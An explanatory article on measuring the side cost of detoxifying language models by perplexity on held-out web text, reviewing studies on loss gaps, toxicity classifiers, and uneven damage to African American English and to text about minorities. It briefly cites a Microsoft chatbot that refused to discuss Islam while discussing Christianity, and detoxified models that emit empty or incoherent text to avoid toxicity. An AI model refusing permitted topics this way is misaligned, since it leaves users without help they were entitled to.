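# Measuring the side cost of alignment methods by perplexity on held-out web text

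## Why detoxified models are tested on ordinary web text

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers train one by fitting it to a large body of writing, much of it from the web, which contains plenty of abuse. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 4.3 percent of the documents used to train GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, were toxic. A model trained on such text can reproduce it, sometimes after an innocent opening. Detoxification is any change meant to make a model produce rude, hateful or abusive text less often. Examples include further training on polite documents and a rule that lowers the probability of slurs during generation.

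Changing a model's parameters to make it less toxic can damage its other abilities. The same parameters that produce insults also produce recipes and court reports, and nobody knows how to guarantee that adjusting them to reduce toxicity will leave everything else unchanged. So researchers who detoxify a model usually report both a toxicity score and a score for its remaining general ability. The second score is very often perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts text.

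### From next-token probabilities to perplexity

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the probabilities sum to one. To test the model on something a person wrote, a researcher looks up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, takes the natural logarithm, flips the sign, and averages over all positions. The result is the cross-entropy loss, in nats per token (the nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

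$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ is the probability of the actual token given everything before it.

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2, their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 1.61. The mean of these is the loss, about 1.50, and the exponential of the loss is the perplexity, about 4.5. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) defines perplexity as the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which gives the same result. A model that spread its probability evenly over four or five tokens at every step would have about the same perplexity. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1, so lower is better.

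Badly predicted tokens weigh heavily in the average. If the third probability in the example were 0.001 instead of 0.1, perplexity would rise from 4.5 to about 14, with the other three unchanged. This matters for detoxification because many methods work by pushing the probabilities of certain words towards zero.

### How researchers score toxicity

Most of the literature relies on one classifier, Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered free since 2017. It scores a short text from 0 to 1 for the probability that readers find it toxic. Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if its rudeness, lack of respect or unreasonableness would probably drive others out of the conversation.

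Gehman and colleagues used the classifier to build a test for language models. They took 100,000 sentences from an open copy of GPT-2's training corpus, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut every sentence in half. The first halves are the prompts of RealToxicityPrompts. The model generates 25 continuations of each prompt, up to 20 tokens long, and Perspective API scores them all. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more.

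Both are worst-case measures, so their values look alarming. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48. If every continuation carried the same independent risk, a toxicity probability of 0.48 would correspond to a risk of about 2.6 percent per continuation. Both measures depend on the number of continuations, so a study that samples fewer will report lower values for the same model.

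The classifier has well-known faults. Gehman and colleagues compared it with their own judgments and found 88 percent agreement on web documents but 80 percent on text from GPT-2. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) found that the classifier agrees less with human raters after detoxification. When strongly detoxified models produced continuations that still scored above 0.75, most were false alarms. Many of these merely mentioned an identity. In the most heavily filtered model's output, 30.2 percent of continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

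The Perspective API classifier has also changed over time. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the classifier and describes how Jigsaw retrained it without version numbers. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49 percent, and the ranking of 37 models on a public toxicity benchmark changed. Toxicity scores from different years are therefore not comparable unless somebody has rescored the old text. Jigsaw will keep the service active only until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and after that nobody will be able to rescore text with it. Some recent papers already use Detoxify, an open-source classifier whose scores are on a different scale.

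### Why low toxicity is not enough

Even a perfect toxicity classifier would give a very good score to a model that answered every prompt with random syllables or with nothing at all, because the classifier measures only toxicity.

Mild versions of this occur in practice. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a detoxified GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, whose continuations became shorter on average. Sometimes the model produced only the end-of-text token, which leaves an empty string, and an empty string counts as non-toxic. The paper found no general collapse into stock phrases. The method in *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* (2022) achieved much lower toxicity than competing methods, but the paper acknowledges that the model often wrote incoherent text to avoid toxic continuations. The rating instructions in *CausalDetox* (2026) have judges score fluency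 separately because "a non-toxic output can be disfluent".

Perplexity on human text detects much of this because probabilities sum to one, so a model that gives more probability to gibberish must give less to real words. Suppose a detoxified model put half its probability on the end-of-text token at every position and shrank everything else in proportion. This would halve the probability of each real token, raise the loss by ln 2 (about 0.69 nats per token), and double perplexity. But if the model did this only at the first position after a prompt, the loss on a thousand-token document would rise by only 0.0007 nats per token, which is too small to notice, even though half the model's answers would be empty.

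### The alignment tax and the loss gap

Perplexity came to be usually reported alongside the toxicity score mostly because it is easy to measure. It needs no labels, since any human-written text supplies the correct next token at every position. It also takes little compute. The full RealToxicityPrompts test requires 2.5 million generated continuations, whereas perplexity needs a single pass over a fixed text and no generation.

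A better reason is that pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of building a model, minimises cross-entropy loss, so a rise in that loss means the model has lost some of what pretraining achieved. Because benchmark scores are hard to optimise directly, the method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses loss on reference text as a proxy for general capability and holds it down during safety training.

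The alignment tax is researchers' term for the general ability a model loses when developers make it safer or better behaved. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the InstructGPT models, argues that the field needs techniques with a low alignment tax because otherwise developers have an incentive to leave capable systems unaligned. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) makes much the same argument about what it calls the "safety tax", which also includes the difficulty of implementing a method.

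Perplexity measures only some of the drawbacks of an alignment method. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates lost performance from the effort of alignment work and the delay before release, and perplexity doesn't measure effort or delay. It measures only one kind of performance, how well the model predicts text, and not whether the model follows instructions or gets its facts right. Many papers therefore add a benchmark such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects.

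The tax can also be negative. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) tested models with and without a prompt for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The prompt made small models clearly worse at coding problems but made models of 13 and 52 billion parameters better at them.

To express the tax in terms of prediction, a researcher takes the loss of the changed model and subtracts the loss of the original model on the same text. The original model is the one before the intervention, or a twin trained without it. The difference is the loss gap, and it equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two perplexities:

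$$\Delta L = L_{\text{changed}} - L_{\text{original}} = \ln\frac{\text{perplexity}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{perplexity}_{\text{original}}}$$

A rise in perplexity from 20 to 22 is a loss gap of 0.095 nats per token, and so is a rise from 10 to 11. Some kinds of text have a high loss under any model, detoxified or not, a problem Welbl and colleagues had to deal with. Subtracting one model's loss from the other's also removes this difference between kinds of text.

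### Two quantities called perplexity

Held-out perplexity is calculated from the probabilities that the changed model assigns to human-written text kept out of its training. For example, *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) detoxifies models by editing their weights and then measures their perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

Many detoxification papers use "perplexity" to mean output perplexity, a different quantity that is measured by having a second, unchanged model score text written by the changed model. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used GPT-2 XL to score continuations that the smaller GPT-2 Large had written under various detoxification methods. Text from the original model had an output perplexity of 25.45. The paper's own method, which adjusts each next-token probability by comparing a model trained on non-toxic comments with one trained on toxic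 comments, raised this to 32.41. GeDi, which also acts during generation, raised it to 60.03.

Held-out perplexity measures how well the model can still predict existing text, whereas output perplexity measures how probable the model's own writing is under another model. A low output perplexity doesn't prove that the model still writes well. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, point out that repetitive text gets a low perplexity because it is easy to predict, while fluent prose in a complex style can get a high one. In their experiments, the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words tracked fluency more closely than perplexity did.

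Output perplexity alone can make a detoxified model look better when it has become worse in other ways. In *UniDetox*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA2-7B on synthetic detoxifying text. At the stronger of two settings, its output perplexity improved from 8.56 to 7.70, but the variety of word pairs in its continuations fell from 0.42 to 0.24 and its MMLU accuracy fell from 41.7 to 36.3 percent.

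Output perplexity also depends on which model scores the text. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) scored the same continuations twice, once with a model from the same family as the one that generated them and once with Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. Text from Google's Gemma 2-2B had a perplexity of 3.36 under the Gemma scorer and 5.31 under Qwen3-14B.

Published tables can use the same label for both kinds of perplexity. Liu and colleagues report output perplexity under the heading "Fluency", while *DAPI* (2025) uses that heading for held-out perplexity on WikiText-2. Both papers start from GPT-2 Large and include the DExperts method, which gets 32.41 in one table and 58.18 in the other. These figures do not contradict each other, because they measure different things. The quickest way to tell which kind a paper reports is to check whether a person or the detoxified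 model wrote the scored text.

### The first check, and its control run

An appendix to *RealToxicityPrompts* set the pattern for testing detoxified models on ordinary web text. Gehman and colleagues had detoxified the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, and wanted to know whether they had weakened it. They measured perplexity on an unreleased, held-out test portion of the web corpus that OpenAI had used for GPT-2.

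One of their methods was domain-adaptive training, which further trains a finished model on text selected to be non-toxic. They made three passes through about 150,000 documents from the least toxic 2 percent of a web corpus. Attribute conditioning trains the model on a random sample of documents, each preceded by a marker labeling it toxic or non-toxic, and then puts the non-toxic marker before every prompt. Vocabulary shifting raises the scores of tokens associated with non-toxic text by an amount the user sets, without changing the model's weights. The researchers kept the markers and shifts on while measuring perplexity, so the figures describe the models as people would use them.

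| Model | Perplexity, all test text | Perplexity, non-toxic part | Loss gap, all test text | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unchanged | 18.04 | 20.25 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 18.57 | 20.79 | 0.029 | 0.23 |
| Further training on toxic text | 18.53 | 20.78 | 0.027 | 0.77 |
| Attribute conditioning | 18.91 | 20.81 | 0.047 | 0.44 |
| Vocabulary shifting, weak | 18.13 | 20.34 | 0.005 | not reported |
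| Vocabulary shifting, strong | 19.00 | 21.38 | 0.052 | 0.39 |

Further training on non-toxic text halved the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts and raised perplexity by 2.9 percent. The largest rise in the table, for strong vocabulary shifting, is 5.3 percent. Gehman and colleagues judged all the perplexities similar to GPT-2's and concluded that the methods had reduced toxicity without weakening the language model. Later studies, including one by Welbl and colleagues, found that other methods, tested on other text, weakened the model more.

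The most informative row is for the model trained further on toxic text. Gehman and colleagues trained it to see how far the procedure could move toxicity in either direction, and it became far more abusive than GPT-2. Its perplexity rose to 18.53, almost exactly as much as the detoxified model's. This model serves as a control because it went through the same procedure without the safety target, so the small rise came from fine-tuning and not from removing toxicity. The two models also score almost the same on the non-toxic part of the test text (20.79 and 20.78), where training on polite documents might be expected to help, or at least to hurt less than training on abuse.

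A stricter control would have used a random sample of web documents, since the most toxic 2 percent of the web is itself unusual training data. The table also gives only one value per model, with no measure of run-to-run variation, so the 0.04 gap between the two fine-tuned models should count as no difference.

The paper's conclusion also goes beyond what its table supports. PPLM, a method that uses a toxicity classifier to alter the model's internal activations as it generates, had the study's lowest toxicity probability, 0.17 on non-toxic prompts, but the researchers did not report its perplexity. The toxicity figure may be low partly because PPLM was so slow that they drew only 10 continuations per prompt.

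## Choosing the held-out text and splitting it by kind

The 2020 check on GPT-2 used an unreleased portion of OpenAI's web corpus, so anyone repeating the check has to choose another text. That choice affects the size of the loss gap and the kinds of damage the check can reveal. For example, a model that has become worse at predicting slang may show no damage on encyclopedia articles.

### The usual corpora

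The closest match to what a model has learned is a validation split of its own pretraining data, which the developer set aside before training. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022) used such a split in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* to test five models of 126 million to 530 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same English corpus of 15 datasets. A validation split has the same omissions as the training data, so if the developer removed forum posts before training, the split cannot show whether detoxification made the model worse at predicting them. Few outsiders have access to such a split for a current commercial model.

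C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a public collection of web pages with about 365 million training documents and 364,608 validation documents. Its makers dropped pages containing words from a list of profanities, insults and slurs. Welbl and colleagues found that 0.6 percent of C4 documents score at least 0.5 on Perspective API, against 4.3 percent of GPT-2's training documents. A word list also removes harmless pages that contain a listed word. C4 also has very little text in some dialects. Welbl and colleagues cite a count that found only 0.07 percent of its documents are in African American English, which over 30 million people speak.

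OpenWebText is the open copy of GPT-2's training corpus. It wasn't filtered with C4's word list, so it keeps more of the web's rougher writing. But researchers also take the non-toxic documents for domain-adaptive training from it, so the same document can easily end up in both the fine-tuning data and the test text.

WikiText-103 has 60 Wikipedia articles for validation and 60 for testing, and WikiText-2 is a smaller version of it. Both are convenient because they are small, clean and fixed. But they contain only encyclopedia prose, with no reviews, recipes, arguments or jokes and hardly any first-person writing.

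The same model can have very different losses on these texts. Welbl and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4. Its loss was 2.37 (perplexity 10.7) on C4's validation documents and 2.87 (perplexity 17.6) on WikiText-103. The increase in loss from filtering the training data also depends on the text. When they retrained the model without any document scoring above 0.05 for toxicity, its loss rose by 0.27 on WikiText-103 but by only 0.17 on the C4 documents with the lowest toxicity scores. Encyclopedia articles contain little abuse, so toxicity cannot explain why the increase was over 50% larger on WikiText-103.

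Recent detoxification papers mostly use WikiText or no held-out text at all. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) reports perplexity on the development split of WikiText for Mistral-7B, a fine-tuned version of it, GPT-J-6B and GPT-2 Medium. *Projecting Out the Malice* and *DAPI* also use WikiText. *Detoxification for LLM* reports only output perplexity, as scored by LLaMA2-7B. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* also reports output perplexity, and uses BOLD, a dataset of Wikipedia sentences about different groups of people, only for prompts. These results can show whether a model still predicts Wikipedia well, but not whether it still predicts the rest of the web well.

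### How overlap and domain mismatch distort the gap

Held-out text should be new to the model, which is hard to guarantee with public corpora. OpenAI left Wikipedia out of GPT-2's training data, but GPT-J's training data included it. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* tests both models on WikiText, so the articles are mostly new to GPT-2 but probably not to GPT-J. C4's validation split is reliably new only to models trained on C4, because other developers crawl many of the same pages.

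If the original model has memorised part of the test text, the loss gap can exaggerate the damage. Suppose 5 percent of the test tokens come from memorised passages, where the original model has a loss of 0.5 instead of its usual 2.5. If fine-tuning makes the model forget these passages, their loss rises to 2.5. The average loss then rises by 0.05 × 2.0 = 0.10 nats per token, even though the model predicts new text as well as it did before.

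Test text that resembles the fine-tuning data has the opposite effect and can hide damage. In *Breaking mBad!*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned multilingual models on 300 neutral sentences in one language, then tested them on 100 neutral sentences per language from the same dataset. Training on the English sentences lowered the average perplexity of BLOOM-7B1, an open multilingual model, from 78 to 6. The model had probably adapted to the dataset's short sentences and to the fixed instruction that the researchers put before each one, since 300 sentences cannot make a model that much better at seven languages.

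Domain mismatch can also raise perplexity when a method does not reduce toxicity. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their 1.3-billion-parameter model on online comments that human annotators had marked as non-toxic. Its perplexity on the pretraining validation split rose from 10.18 to 11.51, a loss gap of 0.123, while its expected maximum toxicity went from 0.57 to 0.58. Fine-tuning on non-toxic web documents cut expected maximum toxicity to 0.47 with a loss gap of 0.021. The loss gap from the comments was nearly six times as large, probably in part because the comments resemble the pretraining data less.

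When a current model's training data is undisclosed, researchers can avoid exact overlap with it by collecting web pages published after training ended. However, language models wrote some of the text on recent pages. A sensible compromise is to report the loss gap on both a standard corpus and a smaller, hand-checked set of recent pages. If the two gaps differ a lot, researchers should find out why before quoting either.

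### Toxic documents in the test text

General web text contains some abuse, and a detoxified model ought to predict it worse. Part of any rise in perplexity could therefore be the intended effect and not a side cost. Because the loss is an average over tokens, the overall gap is exactly the weighted average of the gaps on the parts:

$$\Delta L_{\text{all}} = \sum_k w_k\,\Delta L_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of test tokens that belong to part $k$, and $\Delta L_k$ is the loss gap on that part.

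The formula gives an estimate of how much toxic documents can add to the overall gap. Welbl and colleagues' most heavily filtered model had a loss gap of 0.90 on toxic documents, 0.73 more than on the least toxic ones. If toxic documents make up 0.6 percent of the tokens, roughly the share in C4, this excess adds only 0.004 to the overall gap. At 4.3 percent, the share in GPT-2's training data, it adds 0.031. That would be a large part of a gap like those in the 2020 check, the largest of which was 0.052, but a small part of the gaps that stronger methods produce.

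Wang and colleagues suspected that perplexity rose in their detoxified models because the validation split contained toxic documents and because the fine-tuning data covered too few topics. To test the first cause, they scored the validation documents with Perspective API and measured perplexity again on the least toxic half, tenth and twentieth. The table compares the full split with the least toxic tenth for the 1.3-billion-parameter model. "Self-generated text" refers to their method, in which the model writes documents and then trains on the less toxic half of them. The loss gaps are recalculated from the published perplexities.

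| Model | Perplexity, full split | Perplexity, least toxic tenth | Rise in points, full / tenth | Loss gap, full / tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.18 | 9.31 | – | – |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic web documents | 10.40 | 9.46 | 0.22 / 0.15 | 0.021 / 0.016 |
| Fine-tuned on self-generated text | 11.19 | 10.22 | 1.01 / 0.91 | 0.095 / 0.093 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 11.51 | 10.52 | 1.33 / 1.21 | 0.123 / 0.122 |
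| DExperts | 19.87 | 17.73 | 9.69 / 8.42 | 0.669 / 0.644 |

Toxic documents explain very little of the rise in perplexity after detoxification. Wang and colleagues concluded that toxic documents cause some of the rise because perplexity rose by fewer points on the cleaner text. For their own method, the rise was 1.01 points on the full split and 0.91 on the cleaner text. But the original model also starts from a lower perplexity on the cleaner text, and the same loss gap produces fewer points of perplexity from a lower start. Detoxification multiplied perplexity on the full split by 1.099. The same factor would raise the original model's perplexity of 9.31 on the cleaner text by 0.92 points, almost exactly the 0.91 they measured. In nats, the gap falls only from 0.095 to 0.093, so removing the more toxic nine-tenths of the documents removes between 1 and 2 percent of it.

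The results for DExperts show the same problem with counting points. Between the least toxic tenth and the least toxic twentieth, its perplexity increase shrinks slightly, from 8.42 to 8.37 points, while its loss gap grows from 0.644 to 0.654.

Toxic documents may matter more for the model fine-tuned on non-toxic web documents. Its gap falls by about a quarter, from 0.021 to 0.016, though the whole effect is tiny. Similarity to the fine-tuning data could also explain the drop, because the model was trained on documents from the least toxic 2 percent of a web corpus, which the cleanest validation documents most resemble.

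Toxic and non-toxic text are still worth reporting separately, because a rise in perplexity on toxic text is evidence that the intervention worked, while a rise on non-toxic text is the side cost. The comparison has to use loss gaps, since either kind of text can start with the higher perplexity. Non-toxic text had below-average perplexity for Wang and colleagues' model but above-average perplexity for GPT-2 in the 2020 check. Perspective API is about to close, so a new split needs another classifier, and anyone who still has Perspective scores for a test set should store them with the documents.

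A split by toxicity score has a more serious weakness. Wang and colleagues used Perspective API to choose both the fine-tuning documents and the clean test documents. If the classifier wrongly treats some harmless kind of writing as toxic, that writing is missing from both sets. The model may become much worse at predicting it while the perplexity on "non-toxic" text barely changes.

### Damage to dialects and to text about minorities

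*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest evidence of such damage. The researchers used a public dataset of online comments labeled for toxicity to detoxify GPT-2 Medium in several ways. One was further training on the non-toxic comments. Two others, PPLM and GeDi, steer the model away from toxic text during generation. The researchers then measured perplexity on four sets of tweets.

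Two of the sets contained toxic and non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English, the researchers' term for English with features typical of white speakers. The third contained African American English versions of the same non-toxic tweets. The pairs came from an earlier study in which crowdworkers rewrote real tweets in standard English, so the tweets in each pair mean roughly the same thing and differ mainly in dialect. For the fourth set, Xu and colleagues collected tweets containing words such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Latina", removed any that Perspective API scored as toxic, and sampled 1,000 of the rest.

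Perplexity rose considerably on the toxic tweets, as it should. It rose less on the non-toxic White-aligned tweets and much more on the other two sets. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities. These factors correspond to loss increases of 0.74 and 1.46 nats per token, so the increase was about twice as large on the tweets that mentioned minorities, even though a classifier had judged them harmless.

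Stronger detoxification widened the perplexity gap between dialects. With GeDi's steering off, GPT-2's perplexity on African American English was about three times its perplexity on White-aligned English. As the researchers increased the steering strength, the ratio rose to almost 400. Steering thus multiplied the ratio by about 130, which means the loss rose by 4.9 nats per token more on African American English than on White-aligned English. The researchers used a strength of 0.3 for their main comparison because GeDi's default of 30 gave nearly infinite perplexities.

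Xu and colleagues point out that the methods were trained on comments but tested on tweets, so part of the rise in perplexity on every set comes from the change of domain rather than from toxicity. Comparing dialects within the tweets removes some of this effect, but perhaps not all, since African American English may be further from the training comments than White-aligned English is. Training the same steering methods on the same comments with the toxicity labels shuffled would show how much of the dialect difference arises without any information about toxicity, but the study has no such control run.

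Human ratings gave similar results. The researchers took the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect as prompts and had the models write 30 more tokens. For each prompt, three crowdworkers compared a detoxified model's continuation with one from unmodified GPT-2 and chose which was less toxic, which was more fluent, which was more relevant to the prompt and which was closer in style. Every method reduced toxicity, but most also reduced quality. More than 80 percent of raters found GeDi's continuations less relevant than GPT-2's, and only further training on non-toxic comments avoided a loss of fluency.

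Quality was consistently lower when the prompt was in African American English, especially in relevance. Raters preferred GeDi's continuation on relevance half as often for these prompts as for White-aligned ones. GeDi completed one of the African American English prompts with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". A hundred prompts is a small sample, but the ratings measure something that perplexity does not, and make it harder to dismiss the result as an artefact of near-zero probabilities.

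### Why the damage is uneven

Xu and colleagues blame the toxicity labels. Crowdworkers who do not know African American English often mistake it for abuse, and many genuinely toxic comments are aimed at minorities, so words for minorities appear more often in toxic examples. A method trained on these labels learns to avoid the dialect and the identity words along with the insults. Fine-tuning shifts the model towards text with fewer of them, and steering lowers their probability directly. As an example of how this can affect users, Xu and colleagues cite Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

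Independent measurements support the first step of this explanation. Welbl and colleagues used Perspective API to score the toxicity of tweets from TwitterAAE, a collection sorted by the likely demographic group of each tweet's author. Tweets in African American English had an average score of 0.36, compared with 0.26 for White-aligned tweets. Scores were above 0.5 for 27.9 percent of the African American English tweets and 15.4 percent of the White-aligned tweets.

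The tweets could differ in rudeness, so these scores alone do not prove that the classifier is wrong. Welbl and colleagues also had people rate their models' responses to tweets in each dialect. On Perspective API's scores, the original model had a toxicity probability of 0.72 for African American English prompts and 0.59 for White-aligned ones. Human raters found almost no difference, with average toxicity of 0.11 and 0.10. After detoxification, the classifier still showed a difference (0.22 and 0.14), while the human averages were 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within their standard errors. With only 100 samples for each combination of model and dialect, a small real difference could have gone undetected, but the human ratings show no gap as large as the classifier's.

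The evidence is weaker for the last step, that biased labels lead to a larger loss gap. Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern with several methods and inferred that the labelled data causes it, rather than any one method. But all the methods used the same comments, so the pattern could also come from something else about those comments, such as how little African American English they contain. Retraining on relabelled comments would separate these possibilities, but the paper does not include that experiment.

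Welbl and colleagues found a similar imbalance with a different method. They removed toxic documents from the pretraining data, trained a new model from scratch, and compared its loss on tweets in African American English and White-aligned English with that of a model trained on unfiltered C4. The model trained on unfiltered data already had a loss of 5.53 on African American English and 4.77 on White-aligned English, so its perplexity was about twice as high on African American English (252 and 118). Filtering raised the loss on both dialects, but more on African American English.

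They also distinguished text *by* a group from text *about* it, because a model can get worse at predicting one without getting worse at the other. For text about groups, they used BOLD, with 3,204 Wikipedia sentences about actors and 7,657 about Americans of four ethnic backgrounds. The original model predicted sentences about women and men almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised the loss more for sentences about women than for those about men, and more for the three minority groups than for European Americans.

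The largest increase was for Hispanic Americans, the group for which the original model had its lowest loss (3.46, compared with 3.68 for European Americans). This result does not fit a simple alternative to the biased-label explanation, that detoxification does most damage where the model was already weak, though the results on the tweets might fit it.

### The milder results in Wang and colleagues

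Wang and colleagues repeated the BOLD test on their 1.3-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning it on self-generated text. They measured perplexity, and the last column gives the loss gaps calculated from it.

| Sentences about | Original perplexity | Detoxified perplexity | Rise in points | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male actors | 11.6 | 12.7 | 1.1 | 0.091 |
| Female actors | 11.4 | 12.4 | 1.0 | 0.084 |
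| European Americans | 13.9 | 15.1 | 1.2 | 0.083 |
| Asian Americans | 13.5 | 14.8 | 1.3 | 0.092 |
| African Americans | 14.1 | 15.4 | 1.3 | 0.088 |
| Hispanic Americans | 15.6 | 17.2 | 1.6 | 0.098 |

The rise for Hispanic Americans is a third larger than for European Americans when measured in points, but 18 percent larger when measured as a loss gap, a difference of 0.015 nats per token. The published perplexities have only one decimal place, so rounding could shift that difference by up to 0.013 in either direction. The gap between male and female actors is smaller than the possible rounding error. The table therefore gives some evidence of extra damage for Hispanic Americans, but none of the gender effect that Welbl and colleagues found.

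A high starting perplexity is unlikely to be the main cause of the extra rise for Hispanic Americans in both studies. Wang and colleagues suggest that it mainly explains the rise in theirs, because the original model already had a higher perplexity on those sentences. A high starting point does inflate a rise measured in points, but the loss gap removes that inflation and is still largest for this group. Welbl and colleagues also found the largest increase for this group, even though their model started with its lowest loss there.

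For text about minorities, Xu and colleagues found that PPLM caused a gap of 1.46, while the gaps in Wang and colleagues' BOLD table never exceed 0.1. These smaller gaps do not show that Wang and colleagues solved the problem, because the tests differ in almost every respect. BOLD consists of edited encyclopedia prose and contains no dialect, so testing on it misses the kind of damage that was largest in the tweets. Wang and colleagues' method also changes the model much less than strong steering does. They acknowledge that relying on Perspective API may have filtered out harmless mentions of minorities along with toxic text.

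Anyone repeating these tests should therefore include both kinds of text. Overall perplexity barely changes when loss rises on a rare kind of text. If African American English makes up 0.07 percent of the test tokens and the model's loss on it rises by a full nat, which multiplies perplexity by 2.7, the overall loss rises by only 0.0007 nats. A separate test set of a few thousand matched sentences is far more sensitive. Even then, Welbl and colleagues warn that a small difference between groups does not prove the absence of bias, although a large one is evidence of it. Some methods can stop a model from writing about a group almost entirely while hardly changing its average loss per token.

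### Later studies and other languages

Better test text for dialects now exists. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) introduces 17,479 real tweets in African American English, each with a standard English translation by one of Google's Gemini models and a translation back into the dialect. Three native speakers checked 2,000 of them and agreed unanimously on 91.3 percent of the judgments about whether the meaning was preserved. Earlier datasets often converted standard English into artificial dialect, which tends to underestimate how much real dialect affects a model.

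The paper splits each tweet into a context and a continuation, each with a version in African American English and one in standard English, and calculates the perplexity of both continuations after both contexts. A model without a dialect preference would give lower perplexity to the continuation that matches the context. All six models in the study, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, gave lower perplexity to standard English continuations even after a context in African American English. Double negatives, such as "ain't nobody", produced the strongest preference for standard English. The study tested only finished, instruction-tuned models, so the results don't show how much of the preference came from pretraining and how much from later safety training.

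*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compares a model with and without safeguards, though not by perplexity. Its researchers gave questions in African American English to the standard version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and to an "uncensored" version. The uncensored model's accuracy was about 1 percent lower, and its explanations scored 11 percent higher on a readability formula, meaning its language was simpler. The researchers interpret this as a sign that safeguards may limit how much a model changes its style based on the user's dialect. The 2021 results might lead one to expect the opposite, but this finding concerns how a model answers questions, not how well it predicts dialect.

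Neither study measures perplexity on dialect before and after detoxification, so it is still unknown whether current safety training widens the difference, as the methods of 2021 did. Testing this would take little compute for any model whose developer has released both the base and safety-trained versions, and the new tweet collection would be a good test set.

Evidence from other languages is harder to interpret. Beniwal and colleagues fine-tuned four multilingual models on neutral sentences in one language at a time and tested them on toxic and neutral sentences. The column labels in their tables do not match the languages listed in the paper, so only the averages across languages are usable. These are plain averages of perplexities, so one badly predicted language can dominate them.

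Their results for Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, still allow a useful comparison between fine-tuning on Spanish and on German. Fine-tuning on Spanish lowered the average toxicity score on toxic test prompts from 23.3 to 12.7 out of 100, but raised average perplexity on neutral sentences from 35 to 123. Perplexity on toxic sentences rose by a similar factor, from 36 to 115, so the damage was not specific to toxic language. Fine-tuning on German reduced toxicity almost as much, to 13.6, but lowered average perplexity on neutral sentences from 35 to 24. Since the two runs reduced toxicity by nearly the same amount but moved perplexity in opposite directions, the difference must come largely from the fine-tuning itself. One hundred short sentences per language are too few to tell whether the Spanish training text, an unlucky training run or one badly affected test language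 was responsible.

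## Computing perplexity so that two models can be compared

Once researchers have chosen the test text, calculating the loss gap takes six steps.

1. Save the exact documents, so that both models get identical text.
2. Convert each document into tokens with the model's own tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens.
3. Feed the tokens to the model in windows no longer than the input it accepts.
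4. Add up the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual tokens, counting each token once. If the method changes probabilities during generation, use the changed ones.
5. Divide the total by the number of tokens, or by the number of bytes of text, and flip the sign.
6. Repeat all this for the original model with the same settings, and subtract its loss.

Choices in several of these steps can change perplexity by more than detoxification does. Most of this effect cancels in the difference between the two models' perplexities if both models are evaluated the same way, but not if the original model's perplexity is taken from another paper.

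Formatting affects perplexity as much as wording does. In *Paloma*, a benchmark covering 546 kinds of English text and code, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) report that one model had a perplexity of 391,171 on arXiv papers from one collection and 14 on academic papers from another. The collections overlap in subject, so much of the difference probably comes from how their makers processed the files. The researchers also found that a loading error had turned emojis into hexadecimal code in an earlier copy of TwitterAAE, the collection of tweets sorted by dialect. Hosted datasets can also change, so Marin's *Perplexity Gap Analysis*, the guide to an open-source tool for comparing two models, advises users to keep to one version of the dataset.

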